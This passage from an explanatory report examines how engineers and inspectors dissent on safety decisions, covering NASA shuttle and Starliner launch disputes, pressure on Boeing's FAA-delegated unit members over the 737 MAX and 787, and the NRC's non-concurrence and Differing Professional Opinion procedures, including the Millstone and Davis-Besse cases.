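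Griffin publicly defended the decision and, according to Spaceflight Now, disagreed with the "probable/catastrophic" rating. In *NASA Chief Michael Griffin's STS-121 Flight Rationale Explained*, he argues that falling foam would not stop the shuttle from reaching orbit, where the crew could repair the damage or take shelter in the International Space Station. There was also no quick way to fix the ramps, and NASA had to finish its shuttle flights by 2010. Griffin told the Los Angeles Times that weighing such a risk against the schedule "is what you pay us for as taxpayers" (*NASA Chief Betting on Safe Shuttle Liftoff*).

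Scolese and O'Connor crossed out the printed sentence of agreement on the flight certificate and wrote that they remained "no go" because the shuttle might be lost. Scolese added that he would not appeal, because the crew could wait on the station for a rescue. O'Connor wrote that he would not appeal the Administrator's acceptance of the risk. Two days after the review, O'Connor and Scolese said in *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery* (2006) that they still wanted the ramps redesigned before the launch but believed the crew could return safely.

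This position was reasonable if the crew could rely on the station for shelter. NASA was preparing a second shuttle for a rescue, but it had never flown a rescue mission, and the second shuttle would have used the same kind of tank. There was also no one higher in the agency to appeal to, since the Administrator had already decided.

Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely. That doesn't show that Griffin was right, since a flight with a 4% risk usually returns safely. The refusals didn't stop the flight. Their main effect was to make Griffin clearly responsible for the decision, because he knew what his two most senior technical advisers thought, had to give his reasons, and could not have blamed poor communication if the foam had destroyed the shuttle.

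Both men stayed in senior posts at NASA. Scolese was still chief engineer in March 2007, when he signed the project-management rules that included the dissent procedure, and in 2009 he served as acting Administrator. O'Connor stayed on as safety chief for several more years. Their example may not reassure a junior engineer, who has less standing and no direct access to the Administrator.

### Starliner comes home empty

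Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station in June 2024 on its first flight with a crew. The capsule leaked helium, and several thrusters failed as it approached the station. NASA and Boeing spent the summer testing thrusters on the ground and studying the capsule in orbit. Boeing said it was confident that Starliner could bring the astronauts back.

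NASA disagreed and decided in August to return the capsule without its crew. It said the remaining uncertainty and the lack of agreement among its experts did not meet its requirements for human spaceflight. Inconclusive data had led to a launch in 1986, but this time it led NASA to keep the crew off the vehicle. NASA, the customer, now wanted to wait, while the contractor wanted to go ahead. Starliner landed safely in September, and the astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

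NASA's caution seems justified even though Starliner landed safely, because the astronauts had another way home. If they had boarded Starliner and the thrusters had failed again, they would have had no alternative. Waiting kept them in orbit for about nine months and considerably damaged Boeing's reputation.

NASA's investigation, published in February 2026, was much more critical of how the agency had run the mission as a whole. Its 311-page report covers hardware failures and concerns about the programme's leadership (Central Florida Public Media, 2026). Jared Isaacman, the new Administrator, said the most troubling failure was "decision-making and leadership", EarthSky reported, and warned that it could create a culture incompatible with human spaceflight.

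Michael Roberto, a management scholar who studied the Columbia accident, had concluded that NASA's culture made it hard for experts to express dissent or share bad news. In *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, Roberto (2026) writes that many of the same problems seem to have led to the Starliner failure. If so, the good decision in August came from an organisation in which people had found it hard to disagree, despite two decades of formal protection for dissent.

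Isaacman also reclassified the flight as a "Type A mishap", NASA's most serious category, which includes the losses of Challenger and Columbia. He said NASA should have done this from the start and blamed the delay on internal pressure to keep Boeing involved and flights on schedule, according to ClickOrlando (2026). NASA wanted a second company that could carry astronauts, which gave it a reason to be lenient with Boeing. The US aviation regulator relies on Boeing even more directly, because Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the company's aircraft.

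## Boeing: employees who certify aircraft for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, has far too few engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it lets some companies' employees do much of the checking and sign off on its behalf. This system is called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The company pays these employees, known as unit members, and can promote or dismiss them, but they act for the FAA when they make a safety finding. In 2020, after the FAA accused Boeing managers of harassing unit members, two executives reminded the company's engineering managers that "Boeing-badged ODA representatives are the FAA", according to the Anchorage Daily News.

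For decades the FAA appointed individual engineers inside manufacturers, who dealt directly with FAA staff. Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which Boeing has had since 2009, the FAA authorises the company and the company manages the individuals. In July 2025, 74 organisations had an active ODA, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Webinar* (2025).

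### Appointing a member and making a finding

A company that wants an ODA sends the FAA a draft procedures manual and the names of the people who would run and staff the unit. An FAA panel reviews the manual, interviews staff and visits the site. If the panel is satisfied, the company and the FAA sign a memorandum of understanding, and the FAA issues a letter of designation (FAA's *General ACODA Briefing*).

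The company chooses its unit members, but the FAA now has more say at firms that certify aircraft designs. Under a draft of the current rules (FAA, 2024), FAA staff approve each choice and an FAA adviser is available to each member.

Members make two main kinds of finding. The first is whether a design meets the regulations. Boeing's engineers might submit an analysis to show that a flight-control computer complies, and a unit member decides whether it does. The second is whether an individual finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. An inspector checks this, and the unit then issues the airworthiness certificate that Boeing needs before it can deliver the aircraft. In both cases members must use the same care, diligence and judgment as the FAA, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Ethics Training for Unit Members* (2026).

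A member refuses by not signing. This is close to a veto, because the company can't get the approval through its ODA without that finding. But a manager may be able to find another member who will sign, or persuade the first one to reconsider.

Unit members would not automatically meet I3, the car industry's strictest level of independence. Some also have ordinary company duties, so they may be helping to meet a deadline that they have to ignore when certifying aircraft. In 2021 the Transportation Department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, found that FAA rules did not prevent such conflicting duties (AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021)).

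### What unit members knew about the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high. Software called MCAS, which relied on that one sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

The House Transportation Committee's final report, published in September 2020, listed "conflicted representation" among the main causes of the failure. The committee believed that unit members had an inherent conflict of interest and that several had failed to pass on important information to the FAA. In a 2012 simulator session, for example, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would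 react within about four seconds. Some unit members knew about the session, but the committee found no sign that they had told the FAA.

Another case involved a warning light that tells pilots when the aircraft's two nose-angle sensors disagree. Boeing meant it to work on every MAX, but a software error disabled it unless the airline had also bought an optional display. Boeing discovered the error in 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020. In a letter to the Inspector General, the committee leaders DeFazio and Larsen complained that Boeing had known for more than a year and told its customers only after the first crash. The FAA had taken no action against the unit members involved, saying they "followed their approved process".

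If the FAA was right about the process, then it was a large part of the problem. Nobody needed to threaten these members to keep them from telling the regulator. They may have agreed with their colleagues that the light didn't matter much, or thought that telling the regulator was someone else's job. A rule against pressuring reviewers does little when a reviewer already shares the company's view.

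The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* also found that Boeing's ODA did not ensure that its members were adequately independent. The Inspector General doubted that the FAA's oversight could identify the next serious risk. According to World of Aviation, the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and its office for overseeing Boeing had 47 employees. Boeing had about 1,500 ODA unit members, or roughly 32 for each person in that office.

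### Boeing's survey of its own unit members

Boeing had evidence of pressure before either crash. In 2016, while certifying the MAX, it asked its unit members whether they had perceived "potential undue pressure" in their work for the FAA. Of those who responded, 39% said they had, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House committee obtained the results and published them in 2019.

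The word "potential" makes the first figure hard to interpret. One member might have answered yes because of a tight schedule, another because a manager had threatened their job. The survey covered work on several aircraft, not just the MAX, and didn't establish how often a member had changed a finding. People who had experienced pressure may also have been more likely to respond, though fear could have stopped some of them from responding.

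The second figure is more worrying because a reporting system depends on people's willingness to use it. If more than a quarter of members fear the consequences of reporting, a company can learn very little from a low number of reports about how much pressure they face. Boeing's managers had this result about two years before the first crash.

### Curtis Ewbank's rejected safety feature

Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX's cockpit systems, filed an internal ethics complaint in 2019, after the second crash. The Seattle Times reported the complaint that October. Ewbank wrote that managers had rejected a system called synthetic airspeed during the MAX's development. The system calculates an aircraft's speed from several independent measurements, so it can detect when one sensor is wrong. Boeing had already installed a version on its larger 787.

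According to the complaint, managers objected to the cost and to the possibility that pilots would need more training. Boeing had agreed to give Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if MAX pilots needed simulator training. Ewbank acknowledged that nobody could be certain that synthetic airspeed would have prevented the crashes. It would have had to be connected to MCAS correctly, and Boeing never designed it for the MAX.

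Ewbank's complaint differed from a unit member's refusal to approve a design. A unit member decides whether a design meets the regulations, and the regulations did not require synthetic airspeed, so even a fully independent member could have approved the MAX without it. Ewbank was proposing to make the aircraft safer than the regulations required, and managers could reject his proposal without pressuring anyone in the ODA.

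Ewbank was not the only engineer to complain. The Senate Commerce Committee collected accounts from whistleblowers who said that Boeing had ignored its own specialists while certifying the MAX and the 787. Production workers on the MAX described "relentless" schedule pressure. All of these people chose to come forward, so their accounts do not show how many specialists Boeing listened to. But together with the survey, they make it unlikely that Ewbank's experience was just one engineer's quarrel with a manager.

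### The 2020 law against interference

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It repealed two provisions of a 2018 law that had directed the FAA to speed up certification, partly by making full use of delegation. It also barred any supervisor at a company that makes large airliners and has an ODA from interfering with a unit member. A supervisor who does so can now face a civil penalty, where previously only the company could.

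The US Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* (2020) defines interference in two ways. One is "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as threats or harassment, that a reasonable person would think were intended to influence a member improperly. The other is giving a member other company duties that conflict with their FAA work, whatever the motive.

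The first definition sets a high bar. Shouting at an inspector probably meets it, but quietly holding a refusal against the inspector when deciding on pay rises may not, even though this could do more damage. The FAA has interpreted the rule more broadly. Its *Updated Policy on Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference* (2024) defines interference to include changing a member's pay, duties, workplace or employment status because they reported a concern or considered doing so. An older regulation, which applies to every company with an ODA, also bans "other interference" without requiring it to be blatant.

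### Reporting undue pressure, day by day

The 2024 policy also sets out what happens when a member reports pressure:

1. The member reports it to the company's ODA office, to the FAA team that oversees the company, or to an FAA hotline. At makers of large airliners, the law requires members to report interference promptly to the company.
2. The company must inform the FAA team within two business days.
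3. A company official who helps run the ODA investigates, normally within 30 days, and has another 15 days to send the FAA a report.
4. The FAA team has 30 days to propose accepting or rejecting the report. A separate FAA review team then has 30 days to check that proposal, and the FAA has 15 more to tell the company.

This can take four months, while an argument about a delivery may be over in an afternoon. The procedure can punish managers who apply pressure and discourage others from doing so, but the member still has to withstand the pressure when it happens.

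The company also investigates itself first, which has some advantages because it can interview people quickly and knows who works for whom. The second FAA team exists mainly to check cases in which the company clears itself, where a biased investigation would do the most harm. Unit members may also talk to the FAA about anything, at any time, and the company must not forbid it. A member with doubts like those of Robbie Miller at Uber could phone the regulator without first proving that anyone had broken a rule.

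Companies must also survey every member anonymously once a year, asking whether they know of any unreported interference. Under the two earlier versions of the policy, companies had to fully investigate any yes answer. The FAA called that requirement an error and removed it in 2024, so companies must now evaluate the answers but don't necessarily have to investigate. An anonymous claim with no names or dates is hard to investigate, but the survey is meant to reach members who are afraid to report openly, and they now have less assurance that their answers will lead to anything.

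The FAA took nearly five years to put the whole law into its main ODA rulebook. It issued temporary instructions from 2022, then published the new rulebook, *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2025), on 1 October 2025. Companies then had a year to submit revised manuals, and FAA teams have another three months to approve them, so some approvals may not arrive until January 2027.

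### South Carolina: a light at seat 50

The best-documented cases of pressure come from Boeing's 787 factory in North Charleston, South Carolina. In August 2020 the FAA proposed two penalties totalling $1.25 million (FAA, 2020). The larger one, for $1,066,655, mostly concerned supervision. From November 2017 to July 2019, members of two ODA units reported to managers the FAA had not approved for that role. Managers from outside the ODA also put undue pressure on members between September 2018 and May 2019.

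The FAA's letter to Boeing, as the Anchorage Daily News described it, listed the positions of some very senior people, including the vice president in charge of 787 operations. Managers harassed inspectors to work faster, waited outside aircraft to time them, and threatened to have them replaced. They pressed one inspector to inspect an aircraft that wasn't ready. Managers also refused to interview a well-qualified ODA manager for a promotion after that person filed a report of undue pressure.

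Refusing the promotion was a form of retaliation that is easy to deny, because companies often turn down applicants and a manager can nearly always find a reason. The ODA manager kept the job and the salary, so a count of dismissals would have missed the case. Colleagues who knew about the report and the refused promotion would probably have concluded that reporting could hurt their careers.

The second proposed penalty, for $184,522, concerned events on 26 February 2020, when managers wanted to deliver a 787 to United Airlines by 4 p.m. An inspector found several faults, including a broken light at seat 50. Boeing said soon after noon that the aircraft was ready, but the light still didn't work. The director of the delivery centre texted and phoned an ODA manager about the deadline while a technician from Safran, the light's supplier, replaced the light.

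At least four senior managers came to the aircraft. The ODA manager then discovered that the technician had worked without drawings or instructions, which the inspector needed to see before signing. One of the senior managers became agitated and said loudly that there were no instructions. The inspectors still refused to sign. The problem was resolved to the inspector's satisfaction later that day, and United took the aircraft. The FAA concluded that the technician had made a false entry in the records and faulted Boeing for accepting the repair.

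The inspector's job was to confirm that somebody had done the work correctly and recorded it truthfully. One can sympathise a little with the managers, because a broken cabin light will not bring down an airliner, but the same paperwork also covers parts that matter much more.

The FAA found that the unit members in both cases had done their duty despite the pressure and made sure that aircraft were safe before certifying them. Members can therefore resist pressure, even with four senior managers standing next to the aircraft. The inspector at seat 50 had a clear rule to point to and an ODA manager who checked the facts instead of passing on the pressure. A member judging whether pilots will react to a software fault within four seconds has no such rule and can give in to pressure without anyone noticing.

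The known cases are also a biased sample. The FAA learned about them because people reported them, and a member who stands firm has more reason to file a report than one who has signed something they shouldn't have. Boeing said it had properly reported, investigated and disclosed the allegations and had taken corrective action. If so, its reporting system worked in these cases, although the manager who used it still lost the chance of a promotion.

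### The 737 MAX that a member would not sign

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024 (FAA, 2025). The FAA had found hundreds of quality violations at Boeing's 737 factory and at a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, and Boeing had presented two unairworthy aircraft for certification. Most of the violations did not involve pressure. The period includes 5 January 2024, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because four bolts were missing.

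The FAA also found that a Boeing employee from outside the ODA had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so the company could meet its delivery schedule. The member had already determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. This allegation is more serious than a dispute about how fast to inspect, because the employee was asking the member to certify something the member believed to be false.

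When the FAA announced the fines, it did not say whether the member had signed or what happened to that person afterward, although in 2020 it had explicitly assured the public that the members had done their duty. It also announced no penalty against the employee who applied the pressure. The 2020 law covers only supervisors, and the FAA did not say whether this employee was one.

| Alleged pressure | Proposed penalty | How the case ended |
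|---|---|---|
| Managers harassed 787 unit members and retaliated for a report, 2018–2019 | $1,066,655, including the improper reporting lines | Boeing agreed in December 2020 to pay $1.21 million for this case and the next |
| Managers pressed inspectors over a 787 delivery, 26 February 2020 | $184,522, including quality-control failures | Settled together with the case above |
| An employee pressed a member to sign off a non-compliant 737 MAX, 2023–2024 | $3,139,319 for all the violations | Boeing paid in full in January 2026 |

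Boeing settled the South Carolina cases for only about 3% less than the amount proposed. The FAA (2021) announced the settlement together with another $5.4 million that Boeing owed for failing to meet the terms of a 2015 agreement. Under that agreement, Boeing had paid $12 million and promised to improve its regulatory compliance. It then missed some of its targets, and the FAA found that some managers had not given compliance enough priority. The Day's *FAA fines Boeing $5.4 million for not fulfilling terms of long-running safety* (2021) also described the refused promotion interview. The fines went to the government, so they did not help that manager's career. A later section covers the legal remedies for aviation employees who suffer retaliation.

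Nobody disclosed the January 2026 payment until September, when Shepardson (2026) reported in *Boeing paid $3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* that the FAA and Boeing had confirmed it. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had led a Senate investigation of Boeing, had called the fine inadequate and said the company could absorb such sums as a cost of doing business. Boeing's 2024 revenue of about $66.5 billion supports his point, since the company took in the amount of the fine roughly every 25 minutes. The FAA said it had used its full legal authority, which means a tougher penalty would have required Congress to raise the limits.

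The FAA can impose a larger sanction by suspending or withdrawing all or part of a company's ODA, which hurts more because the company then has to wait for government inspectors. The FAA took over the certification of each new 737 MAX in 2019, after the second crash, and of each 787 in 2022, because of production problems. Both decisions were about the safety and quality of the aircraft, but the FAA's announced response to pressure on unit members has been fines.

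### The expert panel's findings on pay and layoffs

The 2020 law also required an independent panel to examine safety culture and ODA at Boeing. The panel reported in February 2024, after reviewing more than 4,000 pages of company documents and interviewing over 250 people. It made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

Boeing had by then reorganised its ODA so that ordinary business managers had less control over unit members. The panel concluded that this had reduced but not removed opportunities for interference and retaliation. Managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings that decide who is laid off first. The panel also found that employees were unsure how to report safety concerns, and that some doubted the process was confidential or would protect them.

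The panel found that managers had the opportunity to retaliate through pay, but it did not report how often they had done so. The opportunity itself matters because a member deciding whether to refuse has to consider what a manager could do, as well as what managers have done before. A separate reporting line is of limited use if managers in the old line still influence the member's next pay rise. The simplest remedy would be to let only ODA managers set members' pay and rank them for layoffs, and to let the FAA review any sudden change. This would be harder to apply to a member who spends half the week on ordinary design work, because the manager of that work has a legitimate opinion about it.

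Later evidence suggests that the problem persisted. In October 2024 the Inspector General criticised the FAA for failing to resolve allegations of undue pressure on Boeing's unit members, according to Claims Journal, and found that the agency had no effective system for overseeing Boeing's factories. The FAA's 2024 scorecard, which covers ODA holders in general, showed lower performance scores and a rise in significant violations. The FAA changed its rating scale that year, which may explain part of the drop in scores but not the rise in violations.

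### Should the FAA do the work itself?

The main argument for delegation is that the people who understand a new flight-control system best usually work for the company that designed it. An FAA engineer who sees the system for a few weeks may ask a fresh question, but can also miss something that a colleague of the designers would notice at once. Delegation also saves the regulator time. *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), from the aviation trade association NATA, quotes the new rulebook's argument that managing organisations is more efficient than managing many individuals.

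The Alaska Airlines accident also shows the limits of government inspection. The FAA was itself issuing the airworthiness certificate for every 737 MAX when that aircraft left the factory without the four bolts. The cabin wall covered the place where the bolts belonged, so a final inspection by anyone would probably have missed their absence.

From September 2025, the FAA compared its own inspectors with Boeing's by having them carry out the final checks on new aircraft in alternate weeks. In July 2026 it decided that their findings were similar enough to let Boeing certify all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft again (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said that government inspectors could now look for defects earlier in production, where somebody might have noticed the missing bolts.

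This comparison is a better test than most regulators run, and the result favours Boeing's inspectors. It shows that unit members can do the work as well as the government when nobody interferes. But everyone at Boeing knew that the FAA was watching and that the company's privileges depended on the outcome, so managers had a strong reason to leave the inspectors alone. The result doesn't establish whether managers will hold back when deliveries are late and the FAA isn't watching. The comparison also covered only finished aircraft, whereas the MAX's fatal flaw was in its design.

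The FAA will increasingly decide how closely to watch a company based on its estimate of the risk. The FAA's *Questions and Answers (Q&A)* (2025) explains that the new rulebook replaces audits on a fixed schedule with checks spread over one to four years, depending on the company's performance and the complexity of its work. The FAA measures the likelihood of trouble in each type of work partly by counting known problems that the company hasn't fixed. This directs inspectors to known weaknesses, but the count leaves out pressure that unit members are afraid to report, so a company where they stay silent could look safer than one where they complain.

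Since March 2026 the FAA has also required every unit member and the officials who run each ODA to take annual ethics training, which covers members' duties and how to report interference. The training isn't compulsory for the production managers who are most likely to apply pressure, although the 2024 policy advised companies to train others who deal with unit members.

Delegation seems defensible for checking finished aircraft, where the rules are clear and the FAA can repeat a sample of the inspections. It is much harder to defend for new, safety-critical design features such as MCAS, where the important decision is a judgment that an outsider can't easily check afterwards. The FAA would need more engineers to make those judgments, but it could limit the number by reviewing only the novel features itself and delegating the rest. Boeing's difficulties extend beyond airliners, and a later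 section describes a lawsuit against its air-taxi subsidiary, Wisk.

If the government employed the reviewers, the company would no longer control their pay, but they could still clash with their own managers. The US nuclear regulator employs its safety reviewers directly, and it has still needed written procedures for when they disagree with their superiors.

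## Nuclear power: written procedures for disagreeing

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian nuclear reactors in the United States. Its engineers write the safety evaluations that help determine whether a plant may start up, change its equipment or run for another 20 years. When they disagree with their managers, they can formally object in two ways, by filing a non-concurrence against a draft or a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) against a position the agency has already adopted. For plant workers, the NRC has a policy on speaking up and a rule against retaliation.

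### Non-concurrence: objecting to a draft

Before a manager signs an NRC document, several people usually have to agree to it, a step called concurrence. Anyone who wrote, contributed to or reviewed the document, or whose agreement it needs, may refuse. The directive in NRC (2020) lays out what happens next:

1. The employee discusses the problem informally. If that fails, they tell their supervisor and the signer that they will object, and normally submit a form within five business days. It gives their reasons and proposes alternatives.
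2. The manager of the dissent programme checks that the employee is eligible, and may bring both sides together to look for a quick solution.
3. The supervisor reads the form and may join the objection.
4. A senior manager, normally the one above the signer, takes charge and appoints a coordinator. The coordinator agrees on a summary of the issues with the employee and, if the employee wants one, writes an evaluation.
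5. Everyone whose agreement the document needs sees the objection. Those who have already agreed may change their minds.
6. The senior manager signs the form, and the signer can then issue the document, even if the employee still objects.

The objection therefore delays the document until a named superior has considered it, except in rare cases when the signer has to act sooner. NASA's formal dissent process does not guarantee this delay. But the superior is in the same chain of command as the signer and may be just as keen to get the document out.

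Employees can also ask to come off the list of people who must agree to a document, and the NRC then deletes their name from it. This appeals to engineers who want to avoid both approving the document and fighting over it. The supervisor must still tell the signer about the disagreement, but no form records it, so an outsider reading the final version would not know that an engineer had declined to agree.

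### Differing Professional Opinions: objecting to a decision

An employee or a contractor can file a DPO. The submitter identifies the NRC's position, explains what is wrong with it and what could happen if the agency keeps it, and may nominate people to review the dispute. A manager can file on behalf of someone who wants to stay confidential, but the NRC does not accept anonymous DPOs.

Under the directive in NRC (2023), the programme manager screens the submission and can reject a repeat of an old dispute unless there is significant new information. The NRC then sets up a panel, normally of three people, including one of the submitter's nominees if they offered any. The chair usually comes from another office and cannot be the submitter's supervisor or that supervisor's boss. The panel agrees on a summary of the issues with the submitter, examines the evidence and writes a report.

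The report is not binding. The head of the office or region that produced the disputed document, or a deputy, normally makes the decision. An employee who disagrees has 15 business days to appeal to the NRC's executive director for operations, its most senior staff official, or to the commissioners if the office reports to them. The appeal decision is final within the programme. Contractors cannot appeal.

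When the case ends, the submitter can ask the NRC to publish the file, but the official who decided the case also decides how much to release. The rest of the staff can at least see that the case existed and what the outcome was.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making*, a critical account of a 2017 case, points out that a submitter who nominates one of the three panellists can never secure a sympathetic majority. That seems fair, since a panel made up mostly of the submitter's allies would not be impartial either. The larger weakness is that the office whose judgment is in dispute makes the final decision.

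The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's position stays in effect while a differing professional opinion is under review, although managers can act at once on an immediate danger. Under the 2023 goals, a decision could take 135 business days and an appeal another 77. With the time allowed for filing the appeal, the whole process could last almost 11 months.

### What plant operators must do

The companies that run reactors are subject to a different system. The NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026), a letter to the operator of a Michigan plant, describes a "safety conscious work environment" as one where employees feel free to raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation. In a "chilled" environment, something inhibits a group of employees from reporting such concerns. The NRC set out its expectations in a 1996 policy statement and added guidance in 2005.

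The policy is not binding, but a separate regulation forbids companies from punishing workers for raising safety concerns. The NRC can fine a company that breaks that regulation. A worker who wants their job back has to use a federal statute, which a later section covers.

The policy covers workers' silence about safety concerns, which the regulation cannot easily address. To prove retaliation, an investigator must show that someone was punished for raising a concern, and at a plant where everyone keeps quiet, there may be no such person.

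### Millstone: a plant that had to prove its workers would speak up

Northeast Utilities owned the three reactors at Millstone, in Waterford, Connecticut. In 1993 the NRC fined the company $100,000 for harassing Paul Blanch, an engineer who had reported problems with safety instruments. That October, officials reviewing the NRC's handling of retaliation complaints held a meeting in nearby New London, according to a transcript in NRC (1993).

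George Galatis, another engineer, later complained that Unit 1 was breaking the terms of its licence by moving all its hot fuel into a storage pool at once during refuelling. Time magazine put him on its cover in March 1996.

A redacted NRC record describes how one such dispute escalated. An employee concerned about spent fuel wrote to a senior manager that the company's answers were unsatisfactory and that he might "take definitive action, possibly with the NRC". He suggested that an independent review team might satisfy him, but the manager did not respond. The employee later complained that a task force was not addressing his concerns, and took them to the company's safety-concerns programme and to the NRC.

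Northeast Utilities shut down the three reactors in late 1995 and early 1996 because of design and operating problems, according to a later NRC meeting transcript. The treatment of employees became a condition for restarting, though it was not the official reason for the shutdowns. On 14 August 1996 the NRC ordered an independent check of the company's technical corrections. Two months later, a review team found that the work environment and management failures were primary reasons for the continuing trouble over employees' concerns (NRC, 1996).

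On the same day, 24 October, the NRC issued a second order. Before restarting any reactor, the company had to submit a plan for dealing with employees' safety concerns and protecting the people who raised them. It also had to hire an independent organisation to oversee the plan. The overseers had to be people who had never worked on Millstone, and the NRC had to approve their qualifications. They surveyed employees, audited investigations into alleged retaliation, and reported to the company and the NRC at the same time, so managers could not soften the findings first.

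Northeast Utilities used four main tests to judge whether it was ready. Employees had to be willing to raise concerns, line managers had to handle them well, the separate employee-concerns programme had to work, and senior managers had to recognise and deal with retaliation. Surveys helped with the first test, but the others required evidence from actual cases, such as how long concerns stayed open and whether the people who raised them were satisfied.

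A real case for the fourth test arose in August 1997, when managers dismissed two contractors who had raised concerns about motor-operated valves. The company investigated and reversed the dismissals. It then had senior executives review proposed disciplinary action before it took effect. Early review is valuable because a worker who wins a retaliation case years later may already have lost their career.

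The NRC allowed Unit 3 to restart in mid-1998 and Unit 2 in 1999. Unit 1 never reopened. The oversight order stayed in force after Unit 3's restart. In January 1999, *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (Travers, 1999) gave the commissioners the staff's assessment of the company's progress. Commissioner Merrifield voted to close the order, explaining that the company had met its requirements and that performance had improved since the restart (NRC, 1999). He also relied on the company's plans for further independent audits.

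Keeping the order in force after the restart was sensible because evidence from a running reactor is more convincing. Employees surveyed at a closed plant know that a bad result could delay the reopening and threaten their jobs.

The regulator's intervention at Millstone was unusually strong, but it came only after years of complaints. The company could not earn money from its reactors until it persuaded the regulator that workers could object safely, which gave executives a direct financial reason to protect those who did.

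### Davis-Besse: a postponed inspection

In early 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a tube broke off, cooling water would pour out through the hole. In August the NRC asked the operators of similar reactors about their tubes and wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect them by 31 December.

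FirstEnergy wanted to keep its Davis-Besse plant in Ohio running until a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant by the end of December 2001. Their managers accepted a compromise instead of issuing the order, and let the reactor run until 16 February.

In March, workers repairing one of the tubes found a cavity in the reactor's lid. Boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the pressure. The lining held, so nobody was hurt, but the reactor stayed closed for two years.

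The NRC's Inspector General concluded that the agency had let the plant keep running in large part to limit the cost to FirstEnergy. The NRC's chairman rejected this. FirstEnergy later admitted that employees had given the NRC false information about the condition of the lid and past inspections, and paid $28 million to settle the criminal case. NRC managers had therefore weighed the risk of cracked tubes using misleading evidence, without knowing about the cavity.

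No formal dissent stopped the postponement, and the procedures of the time made it unlikely that one could. Non-concurrence began only in November 2006, according to a later version of the NRC directive. The differing-opinion process already existed, and NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (1999) allowed the commissioners to act on matters of immediate safety significance. But an ordinary case would probably have taken too long, because the postponement lasted less than seven weeks and a later revision (NRC, 2004) still allowed 120 days for a decision.

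The NRC also had reason to doubt that the process was working well. In March 2001, five months before it asked plants about their tubes, it appointed a special panel to evaluate the process, according to the panel's NRC report.

A better process might have closed the plant in December, but it could not have revealed the cavity to the NRC, because dissenters can only use the information they have. People at Davis-Besse had seen some of the warning signs, including acid deposits on the lid and air filters that kept clogging with rust. For that information to reach the regulator, they needed to recognise what it meant and be willing to press the point. The damage probably did at least as much as Millstone to show why the work environment inside a plant matters.

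### How often NRC staff object

NRC staff rarely use either process. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports about ten cases a year or fewer, out of thousands of decisions. The scale on an NRC chart of non-concurrences from 2007 to 2019 stops at 25 a year, so even the busiest year had few.

A low number could mean that colleagues settle most disagreements by talking, which the NRC wants them to try first. It could also mean that people don't think objecting is worth the trouble. Boeing at least had survey figures on how many of its unit members were afraid to report pressure.

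It is harder to establish how often an objection changes the decision. The non-concurrence form records whether the employee ended up agreeing, partly agreeing or still objecting, so the NRC could count the outcomes. But the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* recommended that the agency find all the forms submitted so far, store them in one place and assess the process regularly. Until the NRC collected the forms, it could not have known how often objections succeeded. Even a good count would miss cases where a manager improved a draft to avoid a formal objection.

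One DPO concerned how the NRC planned to close a long-running safety issue about debris that could block a reactor's emergency cooling. According to lists of the NRC case documents, an employee filed it on 6 October 2008 and the agency accepted it the same day. The panel began work in early November and reported in March. The decision came on 27 May 2009, almost eight months after the filing, and NRC records show the case had gone to appeal by July.

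The NRC has studied fear of retaliation among its staff. Its 2020 and 2023 directives both cite Inspector General surveys of safety culture and a June 2018 study of reprisals against staff who raised concerns. The revised rules bar managers from blaming an objector for a late document or marking down a DPO submitter's performance appraisal. The rules don't show how common such treatment was, but they suggest that people were worried about it.

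### Faster licensing and faster dissent

President Trump wants to quadruple American nuclear power by 2050, and Congress and the White House have told the NRC to work faster. In the 2024 ADVANCE Act, Congress also told the NRC to keep delays caused by dissent "commensurate with the safety significance of the differing opinion". The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that supports advanced reactors, recommended the same approach.

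In March 2026 the NRC changed its procedures. It now aims to settle a non-concurrence in 11 to 15 business days, compared with 59 in the past, and a DPO in 11 to 21, compared with the old goal of 135. Staff rank each case by safety significance and give more resources to the more serious ones. They also check whether the agency has already dealt with the issue. According to Nuclear News, two trial cases took an average of 7.5 business days.

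A faster process can help dissenters. If an NRC engineer had filed a DPO over Davis-Besse in early December 2001, the new timetable would have produced an answer by early January, while there was still time to close the plant. Some of the old delay arose because panel members had to fit the work around their normal jobs, whereas they now work on the case full time.

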